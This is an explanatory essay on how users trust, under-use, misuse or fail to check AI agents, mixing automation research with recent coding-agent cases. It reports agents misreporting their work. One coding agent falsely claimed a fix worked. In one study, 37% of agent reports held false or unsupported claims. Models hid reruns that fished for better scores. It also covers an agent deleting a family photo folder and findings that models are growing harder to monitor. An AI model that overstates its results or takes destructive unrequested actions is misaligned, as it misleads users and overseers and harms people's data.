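# Reduced Trust in AI Agents: Under-Use, Misuse and Complacency

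## What it means to trust and rely on an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human input between the steps. Users must decide what to delegate, how closely to check the results, and whether to accept them. Psychologists and engineers have studied such decisions for decades, mostly among pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 are about AI agents themselves, and many of these studies are about agents that write software.

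*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. A developer asked a coding agent to fix a server that was producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program look for them. That claim was false, and the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reviewed its code only after the developer complained, and found that the code discarded every database command because each block of commands began with a comment.

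This developer checked the agent's fix. Another might have ignored it and written one by hand, which would have been right in this case but would have wasted an afternoon whenever the agent's fix was sound. A third might have accepted the fix based on the agent's message alone.

A common account links under-use, misuse and complacency in a chain. Users cannot see what an agent does or why, so they lose trust in it and ignore it when it is right. Because they don't know where it is strong, they also use it where it is wrong, and in time they stop checking it and miss its failures. Each step sounds plausible alone, but the sequence is odd because a person who has lost trust in an agent ought to check it more. The steps may follow one another, or they may all result separately from users being unable to tell when an agent is reliable. Deciding which is right requires defining the terms carefully.

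### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust, from Lee and See's 2004 research review *Trust in automation*, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. An "agent" here can be a person or a machine. *Trusting AI Teammates*, a chapter in a 2022 report by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, uses the same definition for AI.

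Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as delegating a task, accepting the output or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so whether it leads to reliance also depends on other factors, including workload and the user's confidence in doing the job unaided. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust a piece of automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

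With an AI agent, a shortage of time tends to increase reliance instead. The work is already done when the user judges it, so accepting it takes a second, while checking it may take an hour. A developer who thinks an agent's database code is usually sloppy might still accept it at ten to five because a release is due at five. That developer relies on the code completely despite having little trust in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard something similar when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One user described being less careful in a rush: "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

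For this reason, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object that software researchers, some of them employees of companies that sell the tools, often treat a high acceptance rate as high trust. Time pressure and the nature of the task can raise acceptance without raising trust. They point out that many developers adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

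Survey figures from 2026 are at least compatible with that. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a summary by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 73% of respondents who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. The full results, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), include a question on trust with 14,304 answers. Only 6.6% trust AI output for many tasks, including important work decisions, while 48%, the largest group, trust it when they can easily verify it, and 12.3% do not trust it for most work tasks. The usage and trust figures cover different sets of people, so they cannot show that any one developer relies every day on something they distrust. Stack Overflow also reports that the share with some trust rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, but the answer options changed between the two surveys,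 so the rise may not reflect a change in attitudes.

The 48% answer may not be about trust. Baltes and colleagues recount that many philosophers tie trust to not monitoring, because someone I watch throughout can disappoint me but cannot betray me. On that view, these developers trust their own checks. Some philosophers go further and hold that nobody can trust software in the proper sense, because software has no feelings or responsibilities and so cannot betray anyone. Lee and See's definition avoids the dispute because it requires only an attitude about whether the agent will help. Whether or not it counts as trust, the attitude of that 48% depends on being able to check the agent's work, which is difficult when the work is out of sight.

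### Calibration and transparency

Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the agent's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot the user's trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Points below the line represent distrust, as with the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

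A user's trust can match an agent's capability on average but not on any particular kind of task. Suppose an agent fixes 95% of page-layout bugs and 65% of database bugs. Given equal numbers of each, it succeeds 80% of the time. A user who expects 80% on every bug is right on average, but trusts the layout fixes too little and the database fixes too much. Lee and See have two further terms for this. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its condition at a particular moment, rather than to the whole system over the long run. Both matter for agents, and from here on "calibration" covers the case-by-case match as well as the average.

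Even good calibration does not guarantee good results. The National Academies chapter cites work showing that calibration stops mattering when a person and an automated system do well and badly on the same cases. Knowing that the agent will fail on a problem does not help a user who would also fail on it.

Transparency is how much a user can see of an agent's actions, its reasons, the results it expects and its uncertainty. Researchers often grade it in levels. Lee and See divide the information people can base trust on into performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user who sees only finished work has little basis for trust except performance, and can judge only the part of it that is visible in that work. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis can be volatile.

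### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for faulty reliance are older, dating from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four kinds. *Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. *Disuse* is neglecting it or using it too little, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how the people still working with it will perform. A modern example would be a software firm that has agents produce forty code changes a day and assigns one person to review them. The reviewer cannot judge that many changes, and so may approve them unread, which is misuse, or reject them unread, which is disuse. This suggests why Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse can promote both.

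In this literature, "misuse" means over-reliance on automation, not malicious use. The term is difficult because Parasuraman and Riley defined it broadly. In their account, over-reliance can result in both biased decisions and failures of monitoring. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) follow them and count operators' insufficient monitoring of an automated system as misuse, which other researchers had labelled complacency.

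For AI agents, it is better to separate misuse from complacency. *Misuse* means accepting an agent's output, or delegating a task to it, when the user should not. *Complacency* means checking less than the agent's error rate and the stakes warrant. Either can occur without the other. A developer who accepts a month of changes without reading them is complacent, but there is no misuse if all the changes are correct. Misuse without complacency occurs when a developer reads a change carefully and runs every available test, but still accepts a faulty change because the fault is a *silent failure*, an error that produces no visible sign. Misuse can also result from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss problems the automation doesn't flag, instead of looking for other evidence. *Under-use*, also called disuse, means not using an agent, or rejecting its output,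 when relying on it would give a better result.

### Counting the errors

Under-use and misuse are easier to tell apart in a table. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent gives a developer 100 fixes, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the developer accepts or rejects each one.

| | Developer accepts | Developer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 70 (sound reliance) | 10 (under-use) | 80 |
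| Agent is wrong | 10 (misuse) | 10 (sound rejection) | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This developer accepts 80% of the work of an agent that is right 80% of the time, so the overall acceptance rate matches the agent's accuracy. Yet 20 of the 100 decisions are mistakes, with ten bad fixes accepted and ten good ones rejected. The developer made both kinds of mistake in the same stretch of work because they could not always tell the good fixes from the bad.

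Trusting the agent more or less in general would not help the developer much either. Accepting every fix would have reduced under-use to zero but raised misuse to 20, while rejecting every fix would have eliminated misuse but produced 80 cases of under-use. The developer can reduce both at once only by getting better at telling correct fixes from incorrect ones.

The choice of denominator matters too. Ten cases of under-use out of 80 correct fixes is a rate of 12.5%, while ten cases of misuse out of 20 wrong fixes is 50%. Dzindolet and colleagues used rates of this kind in a study where participants looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid, accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the group, displayed "present" or "absent", and the participant then decided. Participants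 erred with a probability of 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers conclude that people misused the aid more than they disused it.

That is correct as a statement about rates. But at the same two rates, 100 pictures and an aid that is 90% accurate would give about three cases of misuse and twelve of under-use, because the aid is seldom wrong. Any table of this form also records agreement with the aid, which is weaker than reliance. Some participants who missed a soldier along with the aid would have missed that soldier without it.

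### What is different about an agent

The aid in that experiment gave a single answer about a picture that the participant had also seen. An AI agent differs first in the number of steps it takes. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs an earlier mistake, it completes a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. A user who watches a few steps go well may therefore trust the whole result too much. The result may also be right in five files and wrong in a sixth, so neither accepting nor rejecting all of it is appropriate. Lee and See acknowledged that reliance on automation is often a matter of degree, but treated it as a yes-or-no choice for simplicity.

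People can reject bad advice after reading it, but agents also act, and a user may not learn of an action in time to refuse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes a user whose agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, was tidying a computer desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

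Other users have similar trouble with the parts of an agent's work they cannot see. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while trying two agents, and the study found five barriers to using them well. One was a wrong picture of how the agent works, which the study links to hidden plans and long stretches of independent work. Another was premature trust, which it links to handing over passwords and to actions in the real world. The study did not measure these links, which are informed explanations based on earlier research.

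As agents take over tasks, users are left to supervise. Lisanne Bainbridge described this shift in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation." In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant contrasted copying code back and forth from a chatbot, which kept a person somewhat involved, with using a coding agent that takes one request and iterates by itself. Several interviewees looked only at the visible result.

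People often look at an agent's own account of its work. Yang and colleagues observe that developers rarely follow each action, so this report becomes the main record of what the agent changed and what it established. They checked 435 such reports from real sessions against logs of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. This figure measures how often reports were inaccurate, which is separate from how often tasks failed, since an agent can misdescribe a task it completed or accurately report a failure. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded, sometimes when the agent had made real edits and checks had passed.

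## Why hidden information causes both too little and too much reliance

A user who cannot see how an agent worked still has to decide whether to use the result. In the simplest account, users compare the agent's perceived chance of success with their own and choose whichever is higher. Dzindolet and colleagues call the outcome of this comparison the "perceived utility" of an automated aid. They infer that making an aid more reliable will not increase its use until people believe it outperforms them. For example, a developer who expects to fix 80% of bugs unaided has no reason to switch to an agent that improves from 60% to 75%.

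Errors also differ in what they cost, so the comparison needs weights. A user should rely on the agent when:

(1 − agent's chance of success) × cost of an agent's error < (1 − own chance of success) × cost of one's own error

Suppose a developer is right 70% of the time and an agent 75%. If all errors take equally long to fix, relying on the agent is better. But errors in code that someone else wrote can take longer to trace. If the agent's errors take more than 1.2 times as long to fix as the developer's own, the developer should do the work by hand, because 25% × 1.2 = 30%, which is the developer's error rate. Users have to estimate all of these quantities, and the agent's chance of success is especially hard to judge when its work is hidden.

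### Trust minus self-confidence

The classic evidence for this comparison comes from experiments that John Lee (of Lee and See) and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. One subsystem failed occasionally. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

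Operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and automatic control when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators relied on automatic control. A further experiment with different faults showed the same pattern. The comparison between trust and self-confidence does not explain all of that variance by itself, because the model also included each operator's previous use of the automation and general bias for or against it.

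Trust alone is a much weaker predictor of reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, which averaged 0.15. The three correlations listed for Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment were slightly negative. This is possible because an operator who has high trust in the automation may have even higher self-confidence.

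Patton also ran a new test with about 150 students, who had to dispatch simulated trucks as they filled up while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. They chose twice whether to turn on an automatic alert that signaled when a truck was full. The alert was right 86% of the time. Self-confidence exceeded trust by the widest margin among students who refused the alert both times, and by the narrowest among those who accepted it both times. Trust alone did not distinguish students who accepted once from those who accepted twice. But students rated their trust and self-confidence after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their choices.

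Lee and See describe a driving study that supports the same conclusion. Errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident they could find their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### One average, two opposite mistakes

Hidden information can cause under-use and misuse at once. In a hypothetical example, half of a developer's bugs are local, with the cause in the file where the symptom appears, and half are distant, with the cause somewhere else. An agent fixes 95% of local bugs and 55% of distant ones, so it fixes 75% overall. All errors are equally harmful, and the developer does equally well on both kinds of bug.

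| Developer's own success rate | Can tell local from distant bugs | Knows only the agent's 75% average | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Uses the agent for local bugs only: 87.5% | Rejects everything: 80% | Under-use on local bugs |
| 70% | Uses the agent for local bugs only: 82.5% | Accepts everything: 75% | Misuse on distant bugs |

Both developers know the agent's average exactly, and both make the best choice that this knowledge allows. Each still loses 7.5 percentage points.

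The loss depends on how good the developer is. Someone who succeeds more than 95% of the time should never use this agent, and someone who succeeds less than 55% of the time should always use it, so neither loses anything by being unable to tell the bugs apart. The loss is largest, at ten percentage points, for a developer who succeeds 75% of the time, the same as the agent's average. It is smaller if the developer also finds distant bugs harder, because handing those bugs back to the developer then improves the success rate less.

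*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives general definitions of the quantities in this example. The *rational baseline* is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person, which is 80% for the stronger developer and 75% for the weaker. The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who makes the best possible use of the information in each case, here 87.5% and 82.5%. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

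Under these definitions, whether a decision is faulty reliance depends on what the user could have known at the time. Over 200 bugs, the stronger developer who can tell local bugs from distant ones will accept five wrong fixes for local bugs and reject 55 correct fixes for distant ones. Judged by outcomes alone, all 60 decisions would count as faulty reliance, although the developer had no better policy available.

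Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom when it disagrees with the person. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. They applied this to data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their shortfall. Most of it was discrimination loss, so making participants more sceptical of the AI in general would have improved their performance very little. The main estimate of the benchmark is on the high side because it treats some lucky outcomes in the data as foreseeable, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusions.

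In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that every group would have scored higher by always following it. Telling good advice from bad matters most when the person and the AI are closely matched, as with the developer at 75%.

Reliance loss and discrimination loss describe behaviour, and both can have the same cause. The stronger developer who rejects everything has only reliance loss, even though the underlying problem is that they cannot tell local bugs from distant ones. If they followed the agent in the right share of disagreements but guessed which ones, the whole shortfall would be discrimination loss. A large reliance loss therefore does not prove that someone has misjudged how well the agent does on average. The measure is also harder to apply to agents than to advice, because it assumes that the person already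 has an answer and must choose between it and the one offered. People who delegate a coding task seldom have their own fix to compare, and they can keep part of the agent's work.

Hidden information can also cause both mistakes in one person when an agent's performance changes. Gao and Lee (2006) turned the pasteurisation findings into a formal model in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. In their model, an operator's preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence, and the operator switches modes only when this preference passes a threshold. At each step, the operator's belief about the automation moves a fraction 1/*b* of the way towards its true capability. When the interface is more transparent, *b* is lower and the belief adjusts faster.

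If we ignore the threshold, an operator who succeeds 75% of the time relies on the automation when they believe its success rate is above 75%. Suppose the automation's actual success rate drops from 90% to 50%. The operator's belief falls below 75% after one step with *b* = 2, but after five steps with *b* = 10, and the operator misuses the automation in the meantime. If the success rate instead rises from 50% to 90%, belief passes 75% after two steps with *b* = 2, but after ten with *b* = 10, so the operator under-uses the automation for a long time.

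Gao and Lee compared their model with the behaviour of 24 people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some heard sounds that tracked the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee set *b* to 2 for the group with informative sound and to 10 for the group with noise, and the model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance. They chose these values partly by searching for a good fit, so the result shows that the account is compatible with the data, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

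### When checking pays

Users can also accept an agent's work provisionally and check it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users this choice at every step. They can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer but verify it at a cost. A check is worth making when:

error rate × chance that the check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the check

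Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its tasks, each error costs $1,000, and a check takes $5 worth of time. The check is worth doing only if it finds more than a quarter of the errors, because finding a quarter saves $5 per task on average. A check that finds half of them saves $10, while one that finds a fifth saves $4.

Reviewers are less likely to find an agent's errors when they can't see what it did. A reviewer with a readable record of the agent's commands might find half the errors in five dollars' worth of time, while a reviewer with only the finished files and a positive summary might find a fifth. Even if both believe that the agent fails 2% of the time, checking may be worth the time only for the reviewer with the record. Opacity can therefore reduce checking even when reviewers don't trust the agent more.

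Hidden information can also make checking more expensive. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how deeply to check. Conspicuous errors are easy to find, but deeper checks may mean repeating a calculation independently or consulting an expert. One of the paper's example cost curves is *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* is the depth of the check. If *s* is the share of errors found and the curve is multiplied by a price of *k* dollars, the marginal cost of checking is *k* × (1 + *s*). The worker should continue while this is below $20, the expected loss per task in the example above. At a price of $10, the worker should keep checking until they have found every error. If the price doubles to $20, they have no reason to check at all, because even the first step costs as much as it saves.

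A worker who finds an error also has to redo the task, and the paper includes that cost. If redoing the task costs $600, catching a $1,000 error saves only $400, and the check that finds half the errors is worth $4 instead of $10.

The decision to check, like the decision to rely, depends on how users perceive these quantities. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an agent's task, notes that their willingness to do so depends on how reliable they think the agent is. It warns that optimistic benchmark results can lead them to stop. A user who thinks the error rate is 0.5% instead of 2% will value the better check at $2.50 and skip it. Distrust has the opposite effect. At a perceived error rate of 10%, a check is worth its cost if it finds just over 5% of the errors, so a distrustful user would stop checking only if checks became nearly useless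 or very expensive. In Lee's last pasteurisation experiment, operators likewise looked more often at automation they did not trust.

Reviewers decide how carefully to check based on the loss they would feel themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming an agent's code changes as a cost-benefit decision, and argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If a reviewer personally bears $200 of a $1,000 loss, the better check is worth $2 to the reviewer and $10 to everyone combined, so the reviewer will skip a $5 check that the employer would want. Some researchers go further and argue that infrequent monitoring of a reliable system can be optimal, which would make "complacency" the wrong word for it.

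When people lose little by checking, by contrast, the error rate should hardly matter. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton had 60 students steer a simulated mining drill while an alarm was meant to signal when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Steering earned three minerals a second and responding to a ready cart earned 100, so a two-second look gave up six minerals for a possible 100. Four groups had alarms with different mixtures of misses and false alarms. Students responded to about 97% of alarms whatever the mixture, and the groups did not differ detectably in how often they looked without an alarm. The researchers suggest this is because students gave up so little by looking, but they did not vary that loss, and the groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

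The option to check also changes the outcome for the two developers who cannot tell local bugs from distant ones. Suppose a check finds 80% of the agent's errors and never flags correct work, and each developer redoes the flagged fixes at their usual success rate. Of the agent's 100 fixes, 25 are wrong, and the check finds 20 of them. The stronger developer repairs 16 of these, for a total of 91 correct fixes, and the weaker developer repairs 14, for a total of 89. If checking takes little effort, both should use the agent and check its work.

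Now suppose the agent's work is so opaque that checking finds only 10% of the errors. The stronger developer gets 77 right by checking and 80 by working alone, and so gives up the agent. The weaker developer gets just under 77 by checking and 75 by accepting everything, a gain so small that they may well stop checking. Checking suited both developers when it found more errors, but opacity leads the stronger one to rely on the agent less and may lead the weaker one to rely on it more.

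### What the comparison leaves out

Comparing success rates leaves out the effort of doing the work. If an error costs $1,000, a developer who is right 80% of the time loses $50 less per task, on average, than an agent that is right 75% of the time. If writing the fix by hand takes more than $50 worth of the developer's time, accepting the agent's work is the better choice, even though it looks like misuse when judged by accuracy alone.

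Habit also affects reliance. Lee and Moray's operators rarely changed a subsystem's setting within a session, even after the subsystem failed. The threshold in Gao and Lee's model represents this reluctance. When they set it to zero, their simulated operators kept switching between manual and automatic control, whereas the real operators had spent almost all of each trial in one mode. The share of variance the model explained fell to 6%.

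People may also feel that they ought to do the work themselves. In other versions of the camouflaged-soldier photograph experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the computer aid's answer only after they had given their own. The students then chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. They received 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. In one experiment, about 17% of those with a computer aid said they relied on themselves because they felt morally obliged to. One student thought it "fair" for the reward to reflect their own performance.

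These experiments also provide the strongest evidence that hidden information is only part of the explanation. Some students learned at the end that the aid had done far better than they had, and 81% of them still chose their own answers. They could not tell which answers the aid would get right, but the choice covered all ten trials, so knowing which did better on average was enough to make it.

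Overconfidence may account for some of this. Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed just as well. In Patton's truck experiment, students' accuracy fell from 93% to 81% at matching packages and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks when the task became harder, but their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand hardly changed. A user can therefore know exactly how often an agent succeeds and still make the wrong choice, because they misjudge their own success rate. Feedback on the user's own performance can help too. In a follow-up to the photograph experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues reduced under-use by showing students how the aid's results compared with their own, after each picture, at the end, or both.

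## What users can and cannot see of an AI agent's work

A developer who cannot tell local bugs from distant ones is missing one specific piece of information, and an interface that showed everything else about the agent would not help. Researchers have tried to list what a person working with an agent needs to see. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published one such list, the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, intended for soldiers working with robots.

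### The transparency model

The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them, into perceiving a situation, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the SAT model, which lists what an agent should display to support each of these. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is the outcomes it predicts and its chance of success. Uncertainty belongs to level 3, although one of the paper's experiments adds it to the display as a separate layer.

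That experiment used a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The display has icons for the mule's location and goal (level 1), the main reason for its current plan, such as saving time (level 2), and its predicted resource use on the way (level 3). Auras around some icons represent uncertainty.

A coding agent could display the same kinds of information. Suppose a developer asks one to stop an online shop from sending some customers two invoices.

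| Level | What the agent could display | What the developer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | It has read the checkout page and the email settings, and plans to edit one file | It never opened the code that retries failed payments |
| 2. Reasoning | It thinks customers are clicking "Pay" twice | Automatic renewals also produce duplicates, and nobody clicks anything for those |
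| 3. Predicted outcome | Duplicates will stop, and checkout will be slightly slower | The shop can't afford a slower checkout during this week's sale |
| 3. Uncertainty | No existing test covers invoices | A passing test run says nothing about this fix |

In each row, the developer has information that the agent lacks, and can use it only if the display allows it. The 2018 paper has a similar example, in which an agent bases a plan on three constraints. An operator who can see all three may know from intelligence reports that one doesn't matter, and can tell the agent to ignore it.

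The paper also extends the model so that information flows in both directions. The mule displays its interpretation of what the soldiers around it are doing, so they can see when it is mistaken. A coding agent does something similar when it restates the request before starting work.

The model lists what to display, so it is useful only if the display is accurate and someone has time to read it. A soldier can glance at one mule as it moves, but a developer may come back to an agent that has already taken several hundred steps and may have only the agent's own account of them.

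### Reasoning that users cannot read

The models behind most current agents write out some of their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. How much of it users can see depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public sources. Ten provide visible reasoning and detailed records of their actions. Another six provide summarised reasoning without a detailed record of the tools they used. For many of the agents sold to businesses, it was unclear from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

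An accurate summary of an agent's work can still leave out the important part. In the example above, "Investigated the cause of the duplicate invoices" would be accurate but would omit the mistaken theory about double clicks.

Even the full text may be incomplete, because a model does not have to write down everything that affects its answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

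The institute uses "monitorable" to mean that a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is typically another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. A developer looking for an ordinary bug has a different job but reads the same text, usually in more of a hurry, so I would not expect people to do better where AI monitors struggle.

### "Read 3 files"

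Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a terminal and lists its steps as it works. In February 2026, developers objected to an update that shortened this list. The agent had previously named each file it read and each pattern it searched for, but version 2.1.20 displayed lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern", according to WXLCKNO in *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash*. Users could still see the names by pressing a keyboard shortcut.

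Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* reports developers' objections to a shorter display that left out file names. Developers wanted the names for security checks, for auditing a conversation afterwards, and for confirming straight away that the agent was looking in the right place, so that they could interrupt it before it wasted paid usage. Anthropic's side replied that the shorter display let users focus on "what matters", meaning the changes to the code and the output of commands and outside tools.

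But a list of changes does not show which files the agent left unread. In the invoice example, the change might be a tidy repair to the "Pay" button. The developer would have to check the names of the files the agent read to learn that it had never opened the payment code.

Claude Code also had a verbose mode, intended to meet the same need. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, users replying to bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, said that it was no substitute for the old display, and one found it far too wordy. Another had noticed the missing names and thought they were the only one bothered. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes an open-source tool for getting the information back, which appeared within days.

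Some developers cared a good deal about seeing file names. It is unclear how many, because people who liked the shorter display had little reason to write in.

### When a full log is too long

Anthropic had a reasonable case for showing less. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an hour and each produces 20 lines of output. At two seconds a line, the full log takes three hours and twenty minutes to read. A version with one line per action takes ten minutes. A developer who would skip the full log but read the short one learns more from the short one. The 2018 paper on the SAT model cites a similar proposal by John Lee to simplify displays so that operators would not be overwhelmed. Experiments that vary the amount of detail are needed to determine how much helps.

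The argument supports cutting whatever takes long to read and seldom reveals a problem. That includes the full contents of every file but not the file names, which take about a second each to read and can reveal that the agent is in the wrong part of the program. Several users asked for the names back, or at least for a setting to restore them, which would not have affected other users.

Agents' speed also makes their work harder to follow. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told the programmer Simon Willison that when the product first came out, users had to monitor everything it tried to do, and that Wu read each permission request extremely carefully. Such close monitoring is hard to sustain when an agent works for hours or a developer runs several at once.

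Watching live is of little use with some products. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their index, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Some business agents start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, so there may be nobody watching.

Agents also pass work to one another. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that GPT-5.6 Sol has an "ultra mode" that delegates work instead of leaving it all to a single model. The agent that answers the user may then know about part of the work only from another agent's report. Suppose one agent finds that no test covers invoices, and each agent that knows this has an 80% chance of including the warning in its report. The warning has a 64% chance of reaching the user after two reports and about a 51% chance after three,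 even though every agent may have done its own job well.

### Reports that overstate success

An agent's final report can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training AI models that would match a recent human invention they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

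The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives even a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Readers can allow for this if they know there were ten runs. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based on.

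Epoch's researchers discovered this by checking the results and reading the transcripts, where Fable 5's reasoning described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training). The report left this out, so a user who had only the report would have had no hint of it. Reading transcripts will become a less dependable check if models put less of their reasoning into words.

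Epoch's case involved one difficult research task on which both models were failing, so it cannot show how often agents overstate ordinary work. The 435 coding reports that Yang and colleagues checked are better evidence on that. Epoch's case does show that a report can mislead the reader even when every sentence in it is true.

### Six weeks of worse results

Changes to the product can also make an agent harder for users to follow. In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that its work had got worse, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Their descriptions of the problem varied widely with when they used it and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later attributed the decline to three separate changes.

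| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, to reduce long delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool; probably also usage limits that ran out sooner |
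| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one test |

In early April, a developer who took a long lunch could return to a forgetful agent, while a colleague who worked without a break saw nothing wrong. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had reversed the change to the effort setting and fixed the bug, but had not yet added the instruction about short messages.

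Anthropic also had trouble identifying what was wrong. It says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

An individual user has far less evidence. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 75%. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a week will see 15 successes on average instead of 16, but the weekly count commonly varies by about two through chance alone. The total shortfall reaches twice the ordinary variation only after about 250 tasks, which would take this user about three months, longer than any of the three changes lasted.

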